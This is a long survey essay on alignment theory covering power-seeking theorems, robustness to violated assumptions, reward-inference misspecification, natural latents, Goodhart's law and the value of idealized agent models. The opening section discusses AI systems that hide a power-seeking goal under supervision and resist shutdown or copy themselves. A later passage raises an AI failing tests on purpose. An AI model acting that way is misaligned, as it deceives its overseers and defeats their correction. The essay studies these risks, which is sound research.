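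Other replies don't rely on counting. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI with bad objectives will have an incentive to seek it, but allows that this tendency may not be hard to train away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen it. A system whose goal is power may behave well under supervision, and the rewards for good behaviour would then reinforce that goal. But a system whose goal is to behave well would earn the same rewards, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect the dangerous system to arise.

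*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more specific way that training could go wrong. If an agent is meant to shut itself down but mistakes the steps that lead there for the goal, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them. This argument depends on a particular error in learning, which experimenters could look for. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines real training by testing saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 for reasoning associated with evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. These tests don't assume that goals are random, but they measure only the reasoning a model expresses.

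Tarsney replies that a prediction needn't be certain to matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so his theorems don't establish that the chance is that high.

Optimality was an obvious assumption to relax, because no real agent is optimal, but relaxing it made no difference at the fork, where even an agent that seeks the worst outcome usually goes right. Exchangeability makes a large difference. If every goal values the three rooms equally, the chance that an optimal agent goes right falls from $3/4$ to $1/2$. If training makes "off" the best state nine times in ten, it falls to $1/10$. A theorist can discover this by varying one assumption at a time in the toy model, before spending years on a more general theorem. To relax exchangeability, theorists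 would need to know which goals training favours, which they can't learn by counting the possible goals.

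## Testing whether a result survives when its assumptions fail

At the fork, a large enough change in how likely different goals are reverses the conclusion, but a slight error in the assumption matters much less. If the chance that "off" is the best end state is within 0.01 of $1/4$, an optimal agent goes right with a probability within 0.01 of $3/4$. The exact theorem is therefore still a good guide when its assumption is slightly false, though this is not true of every theorem.

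### What robustness means

Suppose a theorist can measure how far a situation $A'$ departs from an assumption $A$, and writes this distance as $d(A,A')$. Let $c(A')$ be the quantity that the result is about, such as an agent's regret. The most that a violation of size $\delta$ or less can change this quantity is

$$\omega(\delta)=\sup_{d(A,A')\le\delta}\bigl|c(A')-c(A)\bigr|.$$

The result is *robust* if $\omega(\delta)$ approaches zero as $\delta$ does. A bound of the form $\omega(\delta)\le K\delta$ is more useful, because an engineer can calculate from it how accurate the assumption has to be.

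In the two-button example with reversible mistakes, state $s_2$ releases the agent after one step. Suppose instead that at every step it fails to release the agent with probability $\delta$. An agent that tries a button and then sticks with the good one has a regret of at most

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma\delta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the regret is 0.0099 when $\delta=0$ and 0.0100 when $\delta=0.01$, so the result is robust to this small change. When $\delta=1$, the trap is permanent and the regret is 0.99. Robustness to small changes therefore doesn't replace relaxing an assumption, because the relaxed assumption may have to cover cases far from the original one.

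### The same conclusion from several models

Philosophers of science use "robustness" differently, to mean agreement between results reached in different ways. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models simplify reality in different ways and still lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He described truth as "the intersection of independent lies." William Wimsatt later extended the idea to agreement between different instruments and experiments.

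Michael Weisberg described the procedure in 2006. A theorist looks for a conclusion that a varied group of models share, identifies the structure that produces it in each of them, and states that the conclusion follows where this structure is present and nothing interferes. In his main example, which uses models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both species raises the proportion of prey in many of the models, because the predators lose their food as well.

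Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had objected to Levins in 1993 that models may reach the same conclusion only because they share a false assumption. If one of the models is known to be true, a conclusion they all share must be true, but theorists usually know that all their models are false. Weisberg's version partly meets this objection because it relies on separate evidence to establish whether a real system has the shared structure.

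The theorems about power-seeking illustrate why the objection matters. They all assume that goals can be counted or chosen at random, so their similar conclusions are not evidence about goals that training has selected.

### Inferring preferences from a slightly wrong model of behaviour

A system that learns what people want by watching them needs a model of how their preferences lead to their actions, and every such model is wrong to some degree. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how inaccurate the model can be before the inferred preferences are badly wrong. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could only classify an inferred reward function as equivalent to the true one or not, whereas the 2024 paper measures the size of the error.

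A *behavioural model* is a function $f$ that turns a reward function into a policy. In the Boltzmann model, for example, a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward they can expect after that action, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose the learner assumes $f$ but people actually behave according to $g$. Then $f$ is *$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$* if four conditions hold:

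1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$. The learner's reward function $R_1$ is therefore close to the true one, $R_2$.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$. The learner would also do well if its model were correct.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

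The distance $d$ ignores a reward function's overall scale and any part of it that doesn't affect how it ranks policies. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate found exactly which errors are tolerable. The model is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if and only if people who follow $g$ act as Boltzmann-rational people would if their rewards differed by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. This condition is hard to check for real people, so Skalse and Abate also studied some specific errors.

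One is a small error in the observed policy. Skalse and Abate call $g$ a *$\delta$-perturbation* of $f$ if the two models always produce policies within a distance $\delta$ of each other. They prove that if the behavioural model is continuous, a small $\delta$ does not guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards. This holds for every $\delta>0$ and every error bound $\epsilon<1$.

A choice between two buttons shows how this can happen. With $\beta=1$, a person who gets an extra reward of 0.001 for the left button presses it 50.025% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference presses it 49.975% of the time. Their preferences are as far apart as possible, yet distinguishing them with reasonable confidence would take about four million observed choices. Requiring all reward functions to have the same size doesn't help, because someone might get a large reward for either button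 and still have only this tiny preference between them.

Whether this mistake matters depends on the measure of distance. The person in the example is nearly indifferent, so an assistant that always pressed the wrong button would leave them only 0.001 worse off per press. This still counts as the worst possible error because the distance ignores scale. Skalse and Abate accept that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

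An error in the discount factor $\gamma$ can do more damage. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The learner can't tell the reward function $R$ from one that adds

$$0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for every move from $s$ to $s'$, because with a discount factor of 0.98 these extra terms cancel out over time, apart from a constant. With a discount factor of 0.99 they don't quite cancel. They have the same effect as a fee of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ on every move to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 for some state, the learner may wrongly infer a fee of 10 for entering it, and $\Phi$ can be as large as we like.

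Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out $\epsilon$-robustness for every $\epsilon<0.5$ in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true of errors about how the environment works. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an error in the discount factor is a realistic possibility. By contrast, a wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm. A learner that assumes $\beta=2$ when the true value is 1 infers rewards half as large, which rank policies in the same order.

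These are worst-case results over all reward functions. If designers knew that rewards were never very large, for instance, they could rule out the largest fees. But they would have to be sure the restriction didn't also exclude the person's true reward function.

### Natural latents: from an exact theorem to an approximate one

Other exact results still hold approximately when their assumptions do, with a simple bound on the error. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. The paper examines when Alice can be sure that her latent can be translated into Bob's.

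The theorem uses two properties:

- A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known.
- A latent $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if either observable alone is enough to work it out.

Any latent $\Lambda$ that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines any redundant latent $\Lambda'$. Once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_2$ gives us no further information about $X_1$ or anything we could calculate from $X_1$, including $\Lambda'$. But $X_2$ determines $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda$ must determine it too.

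A *natural latent* has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Only a natural latent guarantees this, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's would have to be a function of each.

These conditions rarely hold exactly. Two parts of a container of gas give almost the same estimate of its temperature, but not quite. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a forum post offering a prize for a related proof, describes exact redundancy as too restrictive to matter much in practice. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure each failure in bits. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after seeing one observable, and let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda$ is known. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$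 that remains given $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Their example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and on average leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's note. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the note to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines the note exactly.

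The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables gives a better bound than treating every roll as a separate one. The theorem still requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly in their predictions, and there is no similar bound for small disagreements.

### An approximate theorem that failed

A related result shows that the step from exact to approximate can go wrong. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof called *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It concerns a weaker kind of redundancy, under which $X_1$ and $X_2$ give nearly the same information about $\Lambda$ but needn't determine it. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

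$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the average extra cost of predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is true. For this kind of redundancy, it equals the extra information that one observable gives about $\Lambda$ when we already know the other.

Suppose that once we know either observable, the other adds at most $\epsilon$ of information about $\Lambda$. We then replace $\Lambda$ with a new variable $\Lambda'$, drawn from the distribution of $\Lambda$ given $X_2$. $X_1$ adds no information about $\Lambda'$ once we know $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that $X_2$ adds at most $9\epsilon$ once we know $X_1$. This is true when $\epsilon=0$, because the replacement then changes none of the probabilities.

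They first shrank all the errors by the same factor, so that they only had to consider very small ones. They then approximated the KL divergence by a squared distance between probabilities. Three steps, each of length at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, gave a total distance of at most $3\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which led to the bound of $9\epsilon$.

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the proof. The approximation is valid only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, but shrinking the errors doesn't change the ratio. For example, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 might become 0.00001 and 0.00004. The difference is tiny, but the second is still four times the first. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Further work with Lorell and Wentworth led to examples where it grew by an arbitrarily large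 factor.

The bound also fails in a simple example with two fire detectors. Detector 1 rings exactly when there is a fire. Detector 2 rings whenever there is a fire, but half of its alarms are false. Let $\Lambda$ be whether there is a fire, and let $w$ be the probability that detector 2 rings.

If we know what detector 1 did, detector 2 adds no information. If we know only that detector 2 rang, the probability of a fire is one half, so detector 1 adds one bit. Averaged over all cases, detector 1 adds $w$ bits, so $\epsilon=w$.

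Now replace the fire with a coin toss whenever detector 2 rings. The new variable reports a fire half the time that detector 2 gives a false alarm. Someone who has heard nothing from detector 1 would consider such a report almost impossible, and the KL divergence charges more for a surprise the less likely it seemed. When $w$ is small, the new error is about

$$w\Bigl(\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac1w+0.36\Bigr).$$

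If detector 2 rings one time in a million, the error grows by a factor of 5.3. At one time in a trillion the factor is 10.3, and it increases without limit as $w$ shrinks. (The original theorem also requires every combination of values to be possible, but giving the impossible ones a tiny probability hardly changes these numbers.) The error still approaches zero with $w$, so resampling is robust here in the weak sense. But the bound of the form $K\epsilon$ fails, and a theorist needs that bound to track errors through a longer proof.

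A computer search had seemed to confirm the theorem. The original post reported a largest growth factor of about 8, just under the theorem's limit. Wentworth and Lorell had also found examples that broke the limit, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, but took them for rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood did too at first, but became convinced the examples were real after repeating the calculation with software that could handle such extreme probabilities.

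Lorell repaired the result on 31 October in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}2\Bigr)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(Q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}2\Bigr).$$

The average of $P$ and $Q$ gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does, so no outcome is more than one bit more surprising under the average than under $P$ or $Q$. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so a proof can bound the distance between two distributions by adding up several small steps between them. Lorell proved that after resampling, neither the mediation error nor any redundancy error exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. In the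 detector example, the Jensen–Shannon error falls slightly, from about $0.31w$ to $0.28w$, however small $w$ is.

The repair changes what the theorem means. A small KL divergence guarantees that predictions with the wrong distribution are nearly as good as possible, but a small Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't, because it limits the penalty for rare surprises. Lorell wasn't sure which measure was right for comparing latents.

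The mistake doesn't affect the theorem about translating between Alice and Bob, which doesn't use resampling. It did undermine the proof of a larger claim, that whenever an approximate natural latent of the weaker kind exists, there is also one that each observable nearly determines. In *Small steps towards proving stochastic deterministic natural*, Gillen and Harwood report that this claim holds when the errors are zero, but they could not prove it in general with the KL divergence. In their numerical search, the error grew by at most a factor of 1.82. They consider this moderately strong evidence for the claim, though a similar search had supported the false theorem.

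### Goodhart's law without independence

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Theorists model this with a goal $G$ and a measure

$$M=G+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the measure's error. Someone then selects the options with the highest values of $M$, and the question is what happens to $G$.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal. The effect of stricter selection then depends on how likely very large errors are. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. Stricter selection raises the average goal among the selected options to 0.9, but no further. If both follow a normal distribution, the average goal keeps rising, although the correlation between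 $G$ and $M$ among the selected options slowly approaches zero.

If extreme errors follow a power law and are more common than extreme values of the goal $G$, then $G$ and the measure $M$ can become negatively correlated among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting only a small fraction of the options can then do harm. With an overall correlation of 0.99 between the measure and the goal, they estimate that selection becomes dangerous at about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

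Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. In the normal case, let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error, and $c$ their covariance. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the fraction is 0.80 if the goal and the error are independent. It falls to 0.76 if $c=0.1$ and rises to 0.86 if $c=-0.1$. A small dependence therefore changes the fraction only slightly, and the average goal keeps growing with the threshold.

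Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a>b$, which guarantees a positive numerator because the covariance can't be lower than $-\sqrt{ab}$. With a noisier measure, the numerator can be negative. If $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is $-0.25$, so a higher threshold makes the goal worse. If the goal and the error were independent, with the same $a$ and $b$, the fraction would be $+0.2$.

Their other example combines a goal that averages 1 with an error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The error is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds $x$ is $x^{-(b-1)}$, where $b$ is now a parameter that makes large errors rarer as it increases. For a high threshold, they find that

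$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx m^{-(b-1)}.$$

Among options that score above 100, the average goal value is 0.01 if $b=2$ and 0.0001 if $b=3$, so it falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. The opposite holds for independent errors, where more frequent extremes lead to worse results.

This reversal depends on how we measure the strength of selection. The probability of scoring above a high threshold $m$ is also about $m^{-(b-1)}$, so the chance of a score above 100 is about 1 in 100 if $b=2$ but 1 in 10,000 if $b=3$. If we compare equal fractions of the options, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, the difference disappears, and the top 0.1% have an average goal of about 0.001 for both values of $b$. Under either value, strict selection reduces the goal almost to zero, its lowest possible value.

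El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a worse case. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common when the goal is very low. Strict enough selection then makes the average goal infinitely negative. The covariance between goal and error is zero, so checking only for correlation would not reveal the problem. Small violations of independence are harmless when the variables are normally distributed, but in general no limit on the covariance is enough to rule out this failure.

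### From doubt about a design to doubt about its assumptions

Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a proof about a design leaves only its assumptions in doubt, and that engineers must then check them. If a proof has five assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is at least 75%, even if their failures are related.

Many assumptions, however, are almost certainly not exactly true. No one's discount factor is exactly 0.99, and no one makes mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. Engineers can at best show that an assumption holds to within some tolerance, so a proof helps them only if its conclusion is robust to errors of that size. For preference inference, Skalse and Abate's results mean that no tolerance for the discount factor is small enough unless designers know more about the rewards.

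The UK's AI Security Institute regards this as a central problem. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, warns that a safety guarantee could fail if the model is slightly wrong. It calls for an algorithm whose average regret vanishes even when the environment contains traps and isn't among the agent's hypotheses, and proposes Kosoy's password games as a test. The two-button example rules out such an algorithm for arbitrary traps, so a solution will need a further assumption, such as that the agent has an adviser.

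### Algorithms that test their own assumptions

Learning theorists have found a way to check some assumptions automatically. They study algorithms that learn to sort examples into two classes when some of the labels are wrong. Even for the simplest rules, which separate the classes with a flat boundary, the known algorithms take time exponential in the number of features $d$ if the examples can come from any distribution. If the examples follow a Gaussian distribution, an algorithm can come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error rate in time $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is much shorter when $d$ is large.

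If the examples are not Gaussian, the fast algorithm may fail without anyone noticing. A rule that is wrong on 30% of new examples might be the best available because the labels are noisy, or it might be far worse than another rule. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) describes this as a major and often overlooked problem. It doesn't arise when all the labels are correct, because the best rule then makes no mistakes, so a high error rate on new examples reveals the failure.

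Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a solution in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022): pair the learning algorithm with a *tester* that examines the data. Vasilyan describes the general recipe in a 2025 blog post:

1. Run the fast algorithm to get a rule.
2. Run the tester on the examples.
3. If the tester accepts, use the rule.
4. If it rejects, run a slow algorithm that works for any distribution.

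Rubinfeld and Vasilyan require the tester to usually accept when the examples are Gaussian. For every other distribution, either the tester must usually reject or the fast algorithm must usually succeed anyway. The tester may therefore accept some data that violate the assumption. They do not require it to detect every violation because no test can reliably distinguish a Gaussian distribution from every distribution that is far from it.

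One such tester compares the *moments* of the data, such as the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, with those of a Gaussian. Consider a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ one-sixth of the time each. It takes only three values, so it is far from Gaussian, but its first five moments match those of a Gaussian. A tester that checks only these moments will accept it, which is correct if the proof that the algorithm works uses only these moments.

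With this method, the running time still depends on the assumption, but the accuracy of the result no longer does. Researchers have since designed versions that stay fast when the assumption is nearly true, or when the data come from any distribution in a broad family. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends the definition to algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled.

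Alignment theorists can't apply the method directly to most of their assumptions. The tester needs many independent examples from the distribution on which the rule will be used, and it can't detect later changes in that distribution. An agent also can't take a sample to find out whether a button is a trap, or whether an adviser would avoid every trap it might meet. The method also needs a fallback that works when the test fails. Plaut and colleagues' agent has the mentor as its fallback, but its test for unfamiliar situations has to be perfect.

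Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a derivation, but they don't test whether its assumptions hold. Mathematicians now use Lean on very large proofs written by AI. It would have rejected the faulty step in the proof about resampling. But it would accept a correct theorem about an adviser who never enters a trap, whether or not any such adviser exists, and Lorell couldn't have used it to choose a measure of divergence.

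## Starting from ideal agents or from simple real systems

A theorist who can't tell whether any real adviser satisfies a theorem's assumptions can keep weakening them until one does. Or the theorist can start with existing systems, measure whether the assumptions hold, and generalize from there. Alignment researchers disagree about which approach is better.

*“Bottom-up” agent foundations*, a short forum post, argues for starting with existing systems. It calls the usual work on ideal agents "top-down" and suggests modelling viruses first, then cells, then larger organisms and perhaps societies. Much of this theory wouldn't apply to AI, but some of it might. For example, a body has to stop its cells from multiplying at its expense, so its defences against cancer solve a version of what Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. The best argument for this approach is that cells really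 do optimize and biologists have plenty of data about them. Observations will soon contradict a wrong theory of cancer defences, which may never happen with a wrong theory of AIXI.

Kosoy's main argument for starting with ideal agents is that nobody can safely extrapolate from measurements without a theory. She told Petillo that a trend in today's systems may hold up to some threshold and then break, or engineers may switch to different algorithms. Researchers who revise an empirical model after each surprise see only one step ahead and may miss a cliff three steps away. She adds that theorists can study algorithms before anyone builds them, because algorithms are mathematical objects.

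This is a good argument for having a theory, but the theory needn't start with AIXI. A theory of trained networks could also explain why a trend holds and predict where it will stop holding. Kosoy's case for ideal agents in particular depends more on generality. Nobody knows which algorithms will produce the most powerful systems, and she wants a theory that covers humans too.

### Can theorists take an idealization back out?

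Starting from an ideal agent makes sense only if theorists can later remove what makes it ideal. In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended this method, which he called *Galilean idealization*. Scientists distort a system to make it manageable, then correct the distortions later. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, the electron obeys Newton's mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity, and the new model explained fine details of hydrogen's spectrum. It agreed with Bohr's model for slow electrons, which showed why the simpler model had worked.

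The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, is an even clearer case. It ignores the volume of the molecules and the forces between them. Van der Waals's equation restores both:

$$\Bigl(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\Bigr)(V-nb)=nRT.$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40 bar. A chemist can therefore work out when the simpler law is good enough.

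Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that removing an idealization is rarely this simple. They use examples from economics to distinguish four tasks:

- **Recomposing** a model means putting omitted causes back, although they may interact with the causes already there.
- **Reformulating** it means changing the mathematics, which may be what holds the model together.
- **Concretizing** it means giving an abstract concept specific content. Health economists, for example, turned "utility" into years of life weighted from 0 for death to 1 for full health.
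- **Situating** it means fitting it to a particular case. A model of behaviour that helps to reduce poverty in one place often fails in another.

Their example of Frank Knight's "economic man" is especially close to AIXI. In 1921 Knight gave this imaginary person perfect knowledge and foresight. He later described his creation as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power to reason, so a more realistic version would need those as well as some uncertainty. Similarly, AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what is worth thinking about. A theorist who limits that power has to supply a theory of how to ration thought, and AIXI contains no simplified version of one to build on.

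Knuuttila and Morgan, like Grüne-Yanoff, observe that modellers often start with something simple, so there may be no fuller picture to return to. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), Collin Rice criticizes the related assumption that a model divides into accurate parts that account for its success and inaccurate parts that don't matter. Wyeth and Hutter had this kind of trouble with joint AIXI, where they also lost realizability when they changed the agent's viewpoint.

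Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept much of this criticism but think it applies to an unrealistic standard. Nobody has a complete description of the world to return to, and McMullin wrote only of "gradually adding back the complexities". They argue that an idealized model deserves some trust when its results are close to those of a more realistic model, even if the more realistic model is also idealized.

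The more realistic model can be a new one rather than a corrected version of the first. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities, but they couldn't remove it by adjusting a parameter. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used different mathematics to prove that singularities occur under general conditions, without assuming symmetry. The meaning of "singularity" changed slightly, from a point of infinite curvature to a place where a path through spacetime ends. The two usually occur together, but not always, so physicists have to judge whether the new theorem is about the same thing.

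This describes how results in alignment have changed better than McMullin's account does. To get from an adviser whose most likely action is best to one who is merely sane, Kosoy changed the kind of environment, the agent's information and the proof, rather than correcting one parameter. As with the black holes, this raises the question of whether the new theorem still concerns the original problem.

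Luo and Chua also say that agreement with measurements can justify a model. Physicists took Bohr's model seriously largely because it predicted a known constant of hydrogen's spectrum. Theorists of ideal agents have few measured values to predict.

### A proof in favour of starting with the optimum

*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) gives a formal reason to begin with an optimal agent and add limits. In *bounded rational analysis*, a method for studying human psychology, researchers work out the best possible way to do a task and compare it with what people do. People's errors suggest a constraint, such as limited memory. The researchers then work out the best way to do the task under that constraint, look for remaining errors, and repeat.

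Researchers could instead start by assuming that people have many constraints and remove those they don't need. Fleig-Goldstein argues against this by comparing the question of whether people reason perfectly with the question of whether all ravens are black. Someone who answers "yes" until they see a raven of another colour will eventually settle on the truth either way, while someone who always answers "no" will be wrong forever if all ravens are black. Likewise, a single error can refute the claim that people reason perfectly, but no number of correct answers can prove it, because the next task might be too hard for them.

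To extend this argument beyond one yes-or-no question, Fleig-Goldstein uses a series of constraints on someone who has to draw conclusions from examples:

1. They can't perceive everything relevant, so they have to make inferences.
2. Their memory is finite, so they can only approximate Bayes' rule.
3. Considering each possibility costs energy, so they consider fewer than their memory would allow.
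4. They consider fewer still than they could afford.

Let $H_n$ be the hypothesis that exactly the first $n$ constraints apply. Each constraint causes errors on some task, so data can eventually prove that *at least* $n$ apply. Data can refute but never prove that *at most* $n$ apply, because another constraint might show up on a task nobody has tried. So if $H_3$ is true, some error will eventually refute $H_2$, but if $H_2$ is true, no data will ever refute $H_3$, even though it is false.

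This asymmetry defines what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another:

$$A\triangleleft B\iff A\subseteq\mathrm{frnt}\,B.$$

The frontier of $B$, written $\mathrm{frnt}\,B$, contains the possible worlds in which $B$ is false but no data will ever refute it. A hypothesis is simpler in this sense than one that adds constraints to the same list.

Suppose a researcher assumes $H_3$ before seeing any sign of the third constraint. If the researcher never gives up this assumption and $H_2$ is true, the answer stays wrong forever. If the researcher gives it up after 1,000 tests without such a sign, the third constraint may appear on test 1,001, and the researcher then has to return to the right answer after abandoning it. Waiting for more tests only postpones this problem. A researcher who always chooses the fewest constraints that fit the data will also reach the truth, but will never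 abandon it after finding it.

The guarantee doesn't specify how long this takes. It also doesn't rank different constraints, such as limited memory and limited energy, when neither set contains the other. It doesn't hold for every measure of rationality either. When researchers measure how well calibrated someone's probabilities are, the data can support one answer for an arbitrarily long time and then gradually shift to supporting another.

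### Does the argument apply to AI systems?

The proof requires that making one observation never rules out making another. This is a problem in psychology, because a person who has memorized a list can't go back and learn it a different way. Fleig-Goldstein's solution is to test new people and study what human minds have in common. AI systems meet the proof's requirement better, since researchers can restore a saved copy and test it again under different conditions. But the conclusions then apply to that model, and its successor may have different constraints.

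Traps violate the condition because if a system does irreversible damage in the only world there is, nobody can go back and see what it would have done otherwise.

Fleig-Goldstein also assumes that researchers know what task the agent is trying to do. Anything that makes the agent worse at that task then counts as a constraint, so by definition every agent does as well as its constraints allow. In alignment, researchers are often trying to find out what the agent's goal is. An AI system may fail a test because it can't pass, or because failing helps it pursue another goal. An observer who mistakes the second case for the first will record a constraint that doesn't exist, and the proof assumes that this never happens.

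Even where the proof applies, the rule is for finding the truth eventually, and the harm from errors along the way also matters. Assuming that a system has no limits until it shows one is cautious, because any error overestimates what the system can do. The claim "this system will never cause a disaster" has the same logical form as "all ravens are black", but believing it until the first counterexample would be reckless, because that counterexample would be a disaster.

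The result therefore supports starting with an optimal model when describing what a known kind of agent can do at a known task. It doesn't show that a theory of safe AI should start with AIXI.

### Highly reliable agent designs

The most ambitious programme to start from ideal agents is MIRI's research on *highly reliable agent designs*, which includes the problems in *Embedded Agency*. Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that its supporters and critics often had different arguments in mind. They distinguish four:

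- **Incidental utility:** the research helps somewhat, for example by revealing how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI dangerous.
- **Deconfusion:** researchers can't align minds while they are deeply confused about what agency is. MIRI's comparison is with trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian physics.
- **Precise specification:** a theory of rationality could be exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
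- **Prediction:** a theory could be exact enough to predict roughly how any given agent will behave, including one that nobody designed to be understandable.

Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, whereas prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced systems. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think it was the aim. John Wentworth does pursue it, and hopes for something like statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but in practice lets people calculate how a gas behaves. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is a small step in this direction because it covers any sufficiently competent agent, regardless of how it was built.

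One understandable system is the easier target, but it must also be powerful. Kosoy pointed out to Petillo that a program that does nothing is perfectly safe, and she wants safe systems that can defend people against dangerous ones.

The main objection is that a sufficiently precise theory may not exist. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah expects theories of rationality to lack this precision, and Paul Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that even a precise theory might be no use. AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction are both precise, but he saw no sign that they applied to real AI systems, and an agent built from such a theory might need too much computing power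 to run.

Dewey's argument also implies that the work will be irrelevant if powerful AI arrives before the theory is ready. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI had turned to influencing policy because it didn't expect to have enough time for the theory. At the time, she expected to have several decades, and thought that theory was the best use of any time gained through policy. Her case is weaker if much less time remains.

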